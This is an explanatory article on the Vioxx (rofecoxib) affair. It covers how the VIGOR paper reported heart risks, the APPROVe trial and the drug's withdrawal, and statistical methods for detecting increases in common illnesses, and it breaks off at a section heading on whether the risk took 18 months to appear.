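Doctors who read the VIGOR paper in November 2000 got a more reassuring account than the FDA did. Bombardier and colleagues reported the stomach results as the risk on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but heart attacks as the risk on naproxen relative to rofecoxib, so a fourfold increase appeared as a relative risk of 0.2. They gave the number of heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen. Berman sharply criticises the reversal and notes that the paper also left out the comparison of all thrombotic events, which Merck had submitted to the FDA.

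The paper also omitted three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Merck had stopped counting cardiovascular events for the paper on 10 February 2000 but went on counting stomach events after that date. The three heart attacks fell in between. Curfman and colleagues published the figures with and without them:

| Patients | Heart attacks without the three (rofecoxib, naproxen) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Heart attacks with the three (rofecoxib, naproxen) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
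|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17, 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 20, 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Should have been on aspirin | 8, 0 | Infinite (from 1.65) | 8, 0 | Infinite (from 1.66) |
| No clear need for aspirin | 9, 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 12, 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The three heart attacks made little difference to the overall result, but they mattered more to the paper's account of who was at risk. Four percent of the patients in the trial had a history of heart disease or stroke that met the FDA's criteria for taking aspirin, but were not taking it. These patients had 38% of the heart attacks in the paper. Bombardier and colleagues reported that the difference between the drugs was not significant among the other patients. A doctor could easily conclude that rofecoxib was safe for patients who did not need aspirin, and that those who did could simply take aspirin.

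That conclusion was weak even without the missing cases. This group had only 13 heart attacks, which may have been too few for a real difference to reach statistical significance. Li's larger count of thrombotic events showed an increase among patients with no clear need for aspirin, with a relative risk of 1.89 (1.03 to 3.45).

The journal's editors learned of the three heart attacks in 2001, when the FDA published updated data, but assumed the authors had heard of them too late to include them. In November 2005 they saw a memorandum uncovered in lawsuits over the drug. The memorandum, dated 5 July 2000, showed that at least two authors had known of all three heart attacks four and a half months before publication, in time to revise the paper. The editors also learned from a computer disk that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission.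 In December 2005 they published an expression of concern, a formal notice to readers that an article may be unreliable, and asked for a correction.

Merck and the outside authors stood by the paper. One of the authors, Thomas Schnitzer of Northwestern University, defended it in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that the independent board monitoring patients' safety had chosen the cut-off date for cardiovascular events, and that researchers must not change such rules once they have seen results. He also said that the authors outside Merck had not known of the extra cases until six months after publication, and that the deleted table was empty. He argued that a fivefold risk is essentially the same as a fourfold one.

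Schnitzer was right about the last point, and fixed cut-off dates prevent researchers from stopping the count at a convenient moment. But readers needed to know that the paper counted the drug's benefits for longer than its harms. The authors could have kept the original analysis and reported the later cases beside it. Schnitzer put the gap between the dates at "two weeks or so", which looks too short. By the editors' estimates, patients on rofecoxib contributed another 383 patient-years after the cardiovascular cut-off. That would have taken about five weeks even if all 4,047 patients were still taking part.

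The editors reaffirmed their concern in March 2006. They told Pharmaceutical Executive that the paper should have given roughly equal space to stomach and cardiovascular events. This criticism was more serious than the one about the three missing heart attacks, because adding them would not have given readers the rates of thrombotic events or a fair account of the two explanations. It also applies to the journal, whose editors and reviewers accepted a paper that reversed the ratio and discussed the heart attacks only briefly.

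### The 2001 warning letter and the 2002 label

By 2001 the thrombotic events were public. The cardiologist Eric Topol and his colleagues reanalysed VIGOR that year and reported a relative risk of 2.38, almost the same as Li's figure. BMJ's *FDA warns Merck over its promotion of rofecoxib* reports that they suggested rofecoxib might promote clotting and called for more research.

Meanwhile, Merck was telling doctors that the drug was safe for the heart. In May 2001 it issued a press release titled "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx". The FDA sent the company a warning letter on 17 September. *Merck’s Promotion Of Its Arthritis Drug Rofecoxib (VIOXX) Crosses Legal Lines* (2001), an article in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, quotes the letter at length. The FDA wrote that Merck's campaign "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings"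 of VIGOR and called the claim of a favourable safety profile "simply incomprehensible". It also objected to statements by sales representatives at two pharmacists' meetings and to six audio conferences in June 2000.

The FDA objected that Merck had presented the unproven naproxen explanation as fact, but it did not say in these passages that rofecoxib caused heart attacks. California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads* reported that the agency wrote that "the situation is not at all clear" and that no adequate and well-controlled studies supported the explanation. The FDA told Merck to stop the promotions and write to the health professionals who had received the misleading material.

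The label changed on 11 April 2002, 22 months after Merck had given the FDA the VIGOR results. Speakers at the Senate Finance Committee hearing criticised the delay, during which Merck continued to market the drug heavily. Yates sent doctors the new wording. It included these changes:

- The label now gave the VIGOR figures for thrombotic events, 45 on rofecoxib and 19 on naproxen, alongside those from the two trials in elderly people.
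- It advised caution in patients with a history of ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries restrict the heart's blood supply.
- It advised against long-term use of 50 mg a day. In trials in rheumatoid arthritis, that dose had worked no better than 25 mg.
- It kept the standard stomach warning but added that the risk was significantly lower than on naproxen.

The cardiovascular information appeared under "Precautions", while the stomach risk remained under the more prominent heading "Warnings". On the same day, the FDA approved rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis at 25 mg. The Associated Press's *FDA puts good news, bad news on Vioxx label* (2002) described the result as mixed news for Merck, which could now advertise the drug as gentler on the stomach.

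The new label left both explanations open. It described the significance of the cardiovascular findings as "unknown" and noted that nobody had run a trial designed to compare cardiovascular events on rofecoxib with those on placebo or other NSAIDs. This was accurate, but it gave doctors little help with patients who had no history of heart disease and might take 25 mg for years.

Only a long comparison with placebo could answer the question. According to Pink Sheet, Peter Kim, president of Merck's research laboratories, later said the company had not run one in patients with pain because they would have been hard to recruit. Merck instead added cardiovascular safety to the outcomes of trials for other conditions. One was APPROVe, which had begun before the VIGOR results arrived and was testing whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the colon.

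## What did the APPROVe trial find, and why was the drug withdrawn?

APPROVe found that people taking 25 mg of rofecoxib a day had thrombotic events at nearly twice the rate of people taking placebo. Merck withdrew the drug within a week of learning this, although the FDA had not asked it to.

### A trial about bowel polyps

APPROVe stands for Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx. Adenomatous polyps are benign growths in the bowel, some of which turn into cancer. Tumours often contain COX-2, so the trial tested whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent new polyps in people who had already had some.

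Bresalier and colleagues enrolled 2,586 people aged 40 or over at 108 centres in 29 countries between February 2000 and November 2001. To enter the main trial, participants first had to take at least 80% of the placebo tablets they were given over six weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,287 people to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and 1,299 to an identical-looking placebo.

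The participants were 59 years old on average, and fewer than one in ten had a history of symptomatic disease from narrowed arteries. The trial excluded anyone who had had a heart attack in the past year or a stroke in the past two years. It also excluded people on low-dose aspirin at first. In May 2000, the VIGOR results led the researchers to admit them, up to 20% of participants.

People with a history of polyps do not need a daily painkiller, so half of them could take placebo for three years without leaving pain untreated. This gave APPROVe a background rate of thrombotic events, which VIGOR lacked. APPROVe was also much longer than earlier trials. The osteoarthritis trials that supported the drug's approval had compared rofecoxib with placebo over 672 patient-years, in which 18 patients had a thrombotic event. APPROVe covered 6,386 patient-years, in which 72 patients had a confirmed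 event.

Merck had planned in advance to analyse cardiovascular events in APPROVe, and independent committees adjudicated each possible case. Doctors at the trial centres reported serious thrombotic events in 77 patients on rofecoxib and 44 on placebo, and the committees confirmed events in 46 and 26 of them. The relative risk is about 1.9 with either set of figures, so the committees' decisions did not create the difference.

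### Heart attacks, strokes and heart failure

The first four rows of this table count adjudicated events. The last three count events that the trial doctors reported and no committee checked.

| Patients with an event | Rofecoxib (rate per 100 patient-years) | Placebo (rate per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any thrombotic event | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |
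| Heart attack, unstable angina or sudden cardiac death | 31 (1.01) | 12 (0.36) | 2.80 (1.44 to 5.45) |
| Ischaemic stroke or transient ischaemic attack | 15 (0.49) | 7 (0.21) | 2.32 (0.89 to 6.74) |
| Clot in a vein, a lung or another artery | 3 (0.10) | 7 (0.21) | 0.46 (0.08 to 2.03) |
| Heart failure or fluid in the lungs | 17 (0.6) | 4 (0.1) | 4.61 (1.50 to 18.83) |
| Raised blood pressure | 377 (14.9) | 219 (7.3) | 2.02 (1.71 to 2.38) |
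| Oedema | 111 (3.8) | 76 (2.4) | 1.57 (1.17 to 2.10) |

Heart attacks accounted for the largest part of the difference, with 21 in the rofecoxib group and nine in the placebo group. The rofecoxib group also had more ischaemic strokes, 11 compared with six. The evidence on strokes is weaker, because the confidence interval for strokes and transient ischaemic attacks (brief blockages that cause no lasting damage) is wide enough to include no effect. For all thrombotic events together, a difference at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the drug had no effect.

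The overall rates for the two groups diverged only after about 18 months, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned. Other harms appeared sooner. Average systolic blood pressure rose by 3.4 mm Hg on rofecoxib and fell by 0.5 on placebo, and the gap was visible at four weeks. Heart failure was more common on rofecoxib than on placebo from about the fifth month.

Blood pressure does not seem to explain the thrombotic events. When Bresalier and colleagues adjusted for each patient's blood pressure during the trial, the relative risk fell only from 1.92 to 1.87. Occasional clinic readings measure blood pressure imperfectly, so the adjustment may understate its role, but it would have to understate it greatly for blood pressure to explain a near doubling of risk.

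Ten people died in each group. Six of the deaths on rofecoxib and five on placebo were from heart attack, sudden cardiac death or stroke. With so few deaths, the equal totals are weak evidence that rofecoxib did not increase deaths. A rough 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death is about 0.45 to 2.6, so the risk could have doubled.

The relative risk did not differ significantly between people who already had symptomatic artery disease and those who did not. The estimate was much higher in the first group (9.59, compared with 1.58), as the clotting theory would predict, but its confidence interval ran from 1.36 to 416. The relative risk also did not differ significantly between people who took low-dose aspirin and those who did not.

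One weakness of the trial is that more people stopped taking rofecoxib (32%) than placebo (25%), often because of raised blood pressure or other side effects. The main analysis counted only events that happened during treatment or in the 14 days afterwards, though a later paper, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), reported longer follow-up.

### One extra event per 140 patient-years

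A relative risk does not tell a patient how likely the drug is to harm them. For that, the useful figure is the difference between the two rates:

1.50 − 0.78 = 0.72 extra events per 100 patient-years

A difference of 0.72 events per 100 patient-years means one extra thrombotic event for about every 140 patient-years. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.19 to 1.25, so the true rate could plausibly be from one extra event per 80 patient-years to one per 530. At the average rate, three years of treatment would cause about one extra event for every 46 people.

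This harm was similar in size to the benefit that had justified the drug. In VIGOR, patients on rofecoxib had 0.78 fewer complicated stomach events per 100 patient-years than patients on naproxen. The comparison is rough, because VIGOR tested twice the dose in people with a different disease, and it compared rofecoxib with naproxen, while APPROVe compared it with placebo. Still, it suggests that for many patients the extra thrombotic events could cancel out most of the protection against serious stomach damage.

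Rofecoxib cut the risk of new polyps by 35% in the first year and 19% in the next two, according to *A randomized trial of rofecoxib for the chemoprevention of colorectal adenomas* (2006). The drug was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, but the same paper reported that serious stomach and upper bowel problems were more common on rofecoxib than on placebo.

### The withdrawal

An outside safety board periodically reviewed APPROVe's results. It had no formal rule for stopping the trial and had to use its judgement. Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, told the Senate Finance Committee that the board called the company on the evening of 23 September 2004 and that the data arrived the next morning. Merck contacted the FDA within four days and announced the withdrawal on 30 September.

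The trial ended about two months early. Stopping a trial because of a large difference tends to exaggerate that difference, since a monitoring board is more likely to act when chance has made the difference larger. Any exaggeration here was probably small, because 1,857 of the 2,586 participants had completed three years of treatment.

In its announcement, Merck (2004) said it could probably have kept selling rofecoxib with the new findings on the label. It said it withdrew the drug because patients had alternatives and the data raised questions that it could not yet answer. Gilmartin told the senators that an observational study by David Graham, a safety official at the FDA, had played no part in the decision.

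Merck was selling the drug in more than 80 countries and expected the withdrawal to cost it $700 million to $750 million in sales in the last three months of 2004 alone. Senator Max Baucus said that two million patients were taking it at the time. Merck later paid nearly $5 billion to settle thousands of lawsuits, according to MDedge's *Will headache field embrace rofecoxib*.

The FDA learned of the decision after Merck had made it. The FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), published on the day of the withdrawal, told patients that the risk of a heart attack or stroke caused by the drug was "very small" for any one person. That may be fair for someone who took it for a week after an operation, but it understates a risk of one extra event for every 46 people over three years.

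Withdrawing the drug also ended the research that could have measured its risk more precisely. Merck had planned to analyse cardiovascular events across three large placebo-controlled trials, including APPROVe. The *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* from 2005 describes the other two, which used the same dose: VICTOR, planned for 7,000 patients with colon cancer, and ViP, a six-year trial planned for more than 15,000 men at risk of prostate cancer. Gilmartin said that Merck stopped all its other rofecoxib trials when it withdrew the drug. This was hard to avoid, since few people would agree to take a drug that its maker had just judged too risky to sell. But it meant that APPROVe, with only 72 confirmed cases, remained the strongest single piece of evidence.

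### The FDA's 2005 memorandum

On the day of the withdrawal, both Merck and the FDA cautioned that the result might not apply to similar drugs. Six months later, after its outside advisers had met for three days in February 2005, the FDA concluded that the result probably did apply to them. Two senior officials, Jenkins and Seligman, set out the agency's analysis in a memorandum on 6 April.

They concluded that all three coxibs approved in the United States, rofecoxib, celecoxib and valdecoxib (sold by Pfizer as Bextra), raised the risk of serious cardiovascular events compared with placebo. The best evidence on celecoxib came from APC, another trial in people with polyps, where the relative risk was 2.5 on 400 mg a day and 3.4 on 800 mg. The evidence on valdecoxib came from two short trials in patients who had just had heart bypass surgery.

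However, the results were not consistent. A trial of celecoxib nearly identical to APC found a relative risk of only 1.1, and Merck's two Alzheimer's trials of rofecoxib had found no significant increase in risk. Jenkins and Seligman argued that a conclusion could be sound even if some trials disagreed, but they thought the disagreement made it impossible to say how large the risk was or which coxib was worst.

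They then extended the warning to older NSAIDs, except aspirin. Almost nobody had compared those drugs with placebo over long periods, so the argument was indirect. Several large trials had found similar cardiovascular risks on coxibs and on ibuprofen or diclofenac. If coxibs are riskier than placebo, and some older NSAIDs are about as risky as coxibs, then those older NSAIDs are probably riskier than placebo too.

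This inference was reasonable but not secure. The comparisons with placebo and those with older NSAIDs came from different trials, in different patients. Jenkins and Seligman acknowledged that even the large trials could not rule out a small difference between the drugs. None of those trials tested rofecoxib, and VIGOR, the one long trial that did compare it with an older NSAID, found a clear difference. The later SCOT and PRECISION trials support the argument, but only for celecoxib.

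The memorandum also reports preliminary results from ADAPT, a trial in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease and the only long trial to compare both a coxib and naproxen with placebo. Participants on naproxen had the most deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and those on placebo had the fewest, with celecoxib in between. These results were unpublished and incomplete, but they were the opposite of what Merck's explanation of VIGOR would predict.

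Jenkins and Seligman recommended different treatment for each group of drugs:

- All prescription NSAIDs except aspirin should carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, about both cardiovascular events and stomach bleeding.
- Celecoxib should stay on sale. The outside advisers had supported this by 31 votes to one.
- Pfizer should withdraw valdecoxib, which also caused rare but sometimes fatal skin reactions and had no proven advantage over other NSAIDs.
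- Rofecoxib should return only after the FDA had reviewed a new application and consulted both its drug safety board and its outside advisers.

The advisers voted narrowly that rofecoxib's benefits justified selling it, which gives some support to Merck's claim that it could have kept the drug on the market. But they disagreed about what restrictions it would need, and some worried that it raised blood pressure and caused heart failure more often than other coxibs did.

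### The attempt to bring rofecoxib back

Merck never resumed sales, but a small American company, Tremeau Pharmaceuticals, later tried to bring the drug back for people with haemophilia. Haemophilia is an inherited disorder in which the blood clots poorly, and repeated bleeding into the joints can cause painful, permanent damage called haemophilic arthropathy. Rofecoxib was appealing for these patients because, unlike older NSAIDs, it does not hinder platelets.

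In 2017 the FDA gave the drug orphan status, which offers incentives to develop treatments for rare diseases. Tremeau Pharmaceuticals' *Tremeau and FDA Agree on Phase III Plan for Rofecoxib* announced that the company and the FDA had agreed on what evidence an application would need. Some academics objected that doctors might prescribe the drug to other patients. The Petrie-Flom Center (2020), a health law centre at Harvard, replied that people with haemophilia seem less likely than others to die of ischaemic heart disease. It added that doctors could limit the drug to patients at low risk and check their hearts regularly.

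According to trials.co's *Rofecoxib Efficacy and Safety Evaluation Trial in Hemophilic Arthropathy (RESET-HA)*, a copy of the official registry entry, the trial began in June 2021 and ended in September 2022 with two participants. The stated reason for ending it was low enrolment, not safety. ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which republishes the same registry, still listed the trial as terminated in 2026. Tremeau had also hoped to sell rofecoxib for migraine, a use the FDA had approved shortly before the withdrawal. MDedge reported that the company chose these two conditions partly because the patients tend to have a low risk of heart disease.

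Even with full enrolment, the haemophilia trial would have revealed little about rofecoxib's heart risk. It was designed to compare rofecoxib with placebo for only 12 weeks, then give every participant rofecoxib for a year, and it excluded anyone with a history of major heart disease or stroke. That design suits a study of pain relief, but there would have been very few thrombotic events and, after the first 12 weeks, no placebo group for comparison.

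## Why is an increase in a common illness hard to notice?

Five years of sales revealed little about rofecoxib's heart risk because heart attacks were already common among the people who took the drug, and one caused by rofecoxib looks like any other.

By contrast, an imaginary drug might cause liver failure in one user in 10,000 each year, when the background rate is one person in a million. If a million people took it for a year, about 100 would develop liver failure because of the drug, and only one would have done so anyway. A specialist who saw two such patients in a month would have good reason to ask what they were taking.

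A million people like those in APPROVe would have about 7,800 thrombotic events in a year without rofecoxib and 15,000 with it. Rofecoxib would therefore injure 72 times as many people as the liver drug, but a doctor would have little chance of noticing. A doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib for a year should expect about 1.5 events, compared with 0.8 if none of them took it. Either way, the doctor would probably see one event or none, and could easily blame an event on age, smoking or high blood pressure.

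Nearly half of the events among these rofecoxib users would be excess events, meaning those beyond the number expected from the background rate. No examination of a patient can show whether that patient's heart attack was one of them. The excess appears only when someone compares event rates between people who take the drug and similar people who do not.

In *COX-2 Inhibitors*, an editorial in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, Drazen (2005) described an "uncomfortable conundrum": existing safety systems were good at finding rare injuries, but an increase in a common illness does far more damage to public health.

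### Doctors' voluntary reports

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on voluntary reports from doctors, patients and companies who suspect it has caused harm. On the day Merck withdrew rofecoxib, the company's Peter Kim said these reports had revealed nothing of concern about the drug. Steven Galson, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, said it was "almost impossible" to separate heart disease caused by a drug from the millions of other cases, according to Pink Sheet's *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004).

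A side effect is reported only if someone suspects the drug. Doctors are unlikely to suspect it when the illness has many causes, and still less likely when the disease they are treating also raises the risk, as rheumatoid arthritis does for heart attacks. The reports also don't include how many people took the drug without harm, so nobody can calculate an event rate from them.

Analysts therefore compare a drug's reports with those for other drugs. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, is the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular illness, divided by the same share for all other drugs. In *Comparing Time to Adverse Drug Reaction Signals in a Spontaneous Reporting Database* (2013), Wahab, Pratt and colleagues applied this measure to Australian reports on rofecoxib. They counted a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there were at least three reports and the result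 passed a statistical test.

Australia had no reports of heart attacks on rofecoxib by the end of 2000 and three by the end of 2001. The total reached six in 2002, when the ratio was 2.7 and met the rule. The number of reports rose to 15 by the end of 2003 and 51 by the end of 2004.

This record is better than Galson's remark suggests, since the signal came about two years before the withdrawal. But six reports are very few. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004) estimated that 250,000 to 300,000 Australians were taking the drug when Merck withdrew it. At the rate seen in APPROVe, that many people would have at least 1,700 heart attacks a year. The signal also came after the VIGOR results were public, so some doctors may have reported heart attacks because they had heard of the risk.

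Publicity affected reporting later. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) found 2,422 reports of heart attacks on rofecoxib in the World Health Organization's international collection. The number of reports jumped in 2006 and 2008, long after sales had stopped, but about 93% of the heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal. In this collection, the signal did not cross the usual threshold until the last quarter of 2004.

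Heart attack reports probably began earlier than Patadia and colleagues found. They searched for "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", the medical term for a heart attack. That may be why they found no report before late 2003, although Australia had received its first in May 2001.

Lawsuits also distorted the American record of side-effect reports. Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking*, found that doctors supplied most of the reports on rofecoxib for the period before the VIGOR paper. For the period between the VIGOR paper and the 2002 label change, the number of reports from doctors stayed constant while the number from lawyers grew substantially. The FDA's database identifies who filed a report only from 2002 onwards, so these periods probably refer to when patients fell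 ill, and the lawyers may have filed years later.

A reporting ratio is a poor guide to the size of a risk. In Australia, the ratio for rofecoxib rose from 2.7 in 2002 to 14 in 2004, although the drug had not changed. In the APPROVe trial, people on rofecoxib had heart attacks at about 2.5 times the rate of people on placebo.

### Looking for the excess in medical records

Another approach is to count heart attacks in hospital or insurance records, which do not depend on anyone suspecting the drug. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) tried this with 30,603 heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals between January 1997 and March 2006. It used a method from factory quality control that adds up how far each month's rate exceeds the expected level. A small rise that persists will eventually trigger an alarm, even if no single month looks unusual.

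With 1997 and 1998 as the baseline, the first alarm came in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib went on sale. The rate that month was 9.3% higher than expected. A second alarm lasted from November 2000 to October 2004, just after the withdrawal. The average rate was 18.5% higher while rofecoxib was on sale than in the months before and after.

The first alarm is weak evidence on its own, although the timing is striking and three other diagnoses the researchers checked did not follow the same pattern. The researchers had set the method to give one false alarm every 50 months on average, so there was perhaps a one-in-five chance of a false alarm within the first 13 months of monitoring. They also gave two different averages for the baseline years, 47.1 admissions per 100,000 in the alarm analysis and 41.6 in the before-and-after comparison, and the date of the alarm depends on which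 is right.

Chance is a poor explanation for an alarm that lasted four years, but something other than the drugs could have caused it. The study compared hospital admissions with national prescriptions and did not establish whether the patients who had heart attacks had taken a coxib. Changes in how hospitals diagnosed heart attacks could also have raised the count. The yearly figures fit the drugs less neatly once the growth in total admissions is taken into account:

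| Year | Heart attack patients as a share of all inpatients | US rofecoxib prescriptions (millions) | US celecoxib prescriptions (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 3.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1998 | 3.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1999 | 4.0% | 4.8 | 17.5 |
| 2000 | 4.1% | 20.6 | 24.9 |
| 2001 | 4.4% | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| 2002 | 4.3% | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| 2003 | 4.1% | 19.8 | 23.7 |
| 2004 | 3.5% | 13.9 | 23.9 |
| 2005 | 3.3% | 0 | 14.3 |

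By 2004 the share was lower than before either drug existed, although rofecoxib was on sale for nine months of that year and celecoxib for all of it.

The 18.5% rise in Boston was also probably too large for the drugs to have caused most of it, though they may have caused part. Brownstein and colleagues put American hospital admissions for heart attacks at almost a million a year, so a national rise of that size would mean about 150,000 extra. If each prescription lasted a month, Americans took the two drugs for about 4.4 million patient-years in 2001, the peak year. The drugs would therefore have had to cause more than three extra heart attacks per 100 patient-years, while APPROVe found 0.72 extra thrombotic events of all kinds over the same amount of use. Ordinary users were at higher risk than the people in APPROVe, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold difference.

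Insurance records can link people's prescriptions to their illnesses. In *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, Brown and colleagues (2007) used past records from nine American health plans to simulate a system that checks for harm as new data arrive. The records covered about eight million people over six years, and rofecoxib was among the drugs tested, according to a later review, *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*.

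An analyst who tests the same growing data every month at the usual 5% threshold has far more than a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, because each test could produce one. Brown and colleagues used a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence at each check to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

The researchers examined five drugs with known harms and two that should have shown none. The test detected four of the five harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and gave no false alarms. This is encouraging, but two harmless drugs are too few to establish the false alarm rate. Even without correction for repeated checks, two single tests at the 5% threshold would both give no false alarm about 90% of the time. The researchers also knew which harms to look for. People running a real system would have to monitor many drugs and illnesses at once and judge which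 alarms to believe.

Later studies of rofecoxib reached similar conclusions by other methods:

- Wahab and colleagues used claims data on Australian veterans, comparing how many had a heart attack after starting rofecoxib with how many had one before. By January 2002 the ratio was 1.89 (99% confidence interval 1.35 to 2.66). If doctors avoided giving the drug to people who had just had a heart attack, the ratio would be too high.
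- Patadia and colleagues searched European health records covering 30 million people and found a relative risk of 4.5 in the third quarter of 2000. They did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users, and the estimate later fell to about 2.
- Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, studied British patients who had taken rofecoxib. When they compared each patient's use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's earlier use, an increased risk was detectable within two years of launch. Comparing current users with past users took three years.

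The British estimates also varied greatly with the method. The comparison within patients gave a relative risk of 1.83 over the whole period, while the one with past users gave only 1.18. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that growing sales exaggerate the 1.83, because a patient is then more likely to be taking the drug in any later period, whether or not it is harmful. Records like these could have justified an urgent trial by 2001 or 2002, even though they could not have shown whether the drug raised the risk by a fifth or doubled it.

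### How large a trial needs to be

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, because chance decides who takes the drug. But it must be large enough for the excess to stand out from random variation. The chance that a study of a given size detects an effect of a given size is its statistical power. For a power of 80%, the number of patient-years needed in each group is approximately:

patient-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r0 + r1) ÷ (r1 − r0)²

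Here r0 is the background rate and r1 is the rate on the drug, both per patient-year. The trial is meant to detect the excess, r1 − r0. The random error in that difference depends on the sum, r0 + r1, because the number of events in each group varies by chance, with a variance about equal to the expected number. If each group contributes T patient-years, the standard error of the difference, which measures its typical random error, is about √((r0 + r1) ÷ T).

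The two constants determine how large the excess must be relative to that error. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen only 5% of the time with a harmless drug. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the trial would detect it only half the time, because chance would push the result below the threshold as often as above it. If the true difference were 0.84 standard errors larger, the trial would detect it 80% of the time. Setting r1 − r0 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for T gives the formula.

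With APPROVe's rates of 0.78 and 1.50 events per 100 patient-years, the calculation is:

2.80² × (0.0078 + 0.0150) ÷ (0.0150 − 0.0078)² ≈ 3,400 patient-years per group

APPROVe had 3,059 patient-years on rofecoxib and 3,327 on placebo, close to the number required. Even so, if these were the true rates, a trial of that size would miss the difference about one time in four.

Smaller increases are much harder to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The table uses APPROVe's background rate throughout and assumes that the risk is constant and nobody drops out:

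| Increase in risk | Patient-years per group | Expected events in both groups together | People per group in a three-year trial | People per group in a six-week trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92%, as in APPROVe | 3,400 | 80 | 1,150 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 200 | 3,350 | 87,000 |
| 20% | 55,000 | 950 | 18,400 | 480,000 |

A 20% increase matters when millions of people take the drug. At this background rate, it would mean about 1,600 extra thrombotic events per million patient-years, but a trial would need to be 16 times the size of APPROVe to detect it reliably.

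The trials that supported rofecoxib's approval were far too small to reliably detect an increase in thrombotic events. Their comparison with placebo covered 672 patient-years in all, which gave only about a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the rate. Wahab and colleagues note that five of the seven placebo-controlled trials before approval lasted only six weeks.

A later trial, ADVANTAGE, enrolled 5,557 patients, more than twice as many as APPROVe, but recorded far fewer events. Langton and colleagues report that 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.3% on naproxen had a heart attack or stroke or died, about 20 people in all. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.2 percentage points lower on rofecoxib to 0.4 higher, so the result was compatible with both no difference and a doubling of the risk.

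Researchers can use a smaller trial if they choose patients at higher risk. If the background rate is ten times as high and the relative risk is the same, the trial needs only a tenth as many patient-years. This helps to explain how one of the valdecoxib trials in heart bypass patients found harm so quickly. Drazen notes that the patients took coxibs for only ten days, yet the increase in cardiovascular events was clear within 30 days.

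### Delayed risk and undetected early risk

A short trial may miss a drug's heart attack risk for two reasons. The risk may be delayed, rising only after some period of exposure. Or it may be present from the start but have caused too few events to be detected.

Adding participants to a trial helps detect a risk only if the risk begins before the trial ends. A six-week trial with 30,000 people in each group would probably detect a near doubling of heart risk that began with the first tablet. If the increase began in the seventh month, the same trial would miss it, and so would one with a million people in each group. The larger trial would be more misleading, because its narrow confidence interval would seem to rule out any meaningful harm.

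An early increase in risk could easily have gone undetected in the first weeks of APPROVe. Bresalier and colleagues recorded only two confirmed thrombotic events by week 4, one in each group. If rofecoxib had no effect that early, the expected number was about 0.8 in each group. If it nearly doubled the risk from the first day, the expected numbers were about 1.5 on rofecoxib and 0.8 on placebo. One event in each group would be unsurprising either way.

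Researchers sometimes conclude that a risk is delayed because the increase is statistically significant in long-term users but not in new ones. That conclusion does not follow, as the British comparison with past users illustrates:

| Length of continuous use | Relative risk compared with past users (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | 1.05 (0.91 to 1.20) |
| 1 to 3 months | 1.12 (0.96 to 1.30) |
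| 3 to 6 months | 1.28 (1.08 to 1.52) |
| More than 6 months | 1.25 (1.11 to 1.42) |

Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a significant increase only after three months of use. But a constant increase of 15% lies inside all four intervals, so the figures are consistent with either a risk present from the first month or one that grew. To show that a risk is delayed, researchers need evidence that the early and late relative risks differ, and enough early events to make that comparison informative.

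Whether a drug's risk is delayed or present from the start matters most to people who take it briefly. Two weeks of rofecoxib after an operation would have been safe for the heart if the risk was delayed. But if it was present from the start, those patients were exposed to it too, and some of the heart attacks it caused would have happened within days of the first dose.

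## Did the extra risk really take 18 months to appear?

The extra risk probably appeared sooner, though the evidence for this is stronger at 50 mg a day than at the usual 25 mg. The 18-month figure came from a single analysis of the APPROVe trial. In June 2006 *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, deleted the statements based on that analysis.

The timing mattered in court because, if the extra risk took 18 months to appear, rofecoxib could not have caused a heart attack in someone who had used it for only a few weeks. Merck's lawyers relied on this argument when the company faced more than 10,000 lawsuits, according to Smith (2006), in *Medical journal publishes Vioxx correction*. But a Texas jury awarded $32 million to the family of a man who had taken the drug for less than a month, according to HealthDay's *Journal corrects Vioxx article to reflect short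 term heart risk* (2006).

### Where the figure came from

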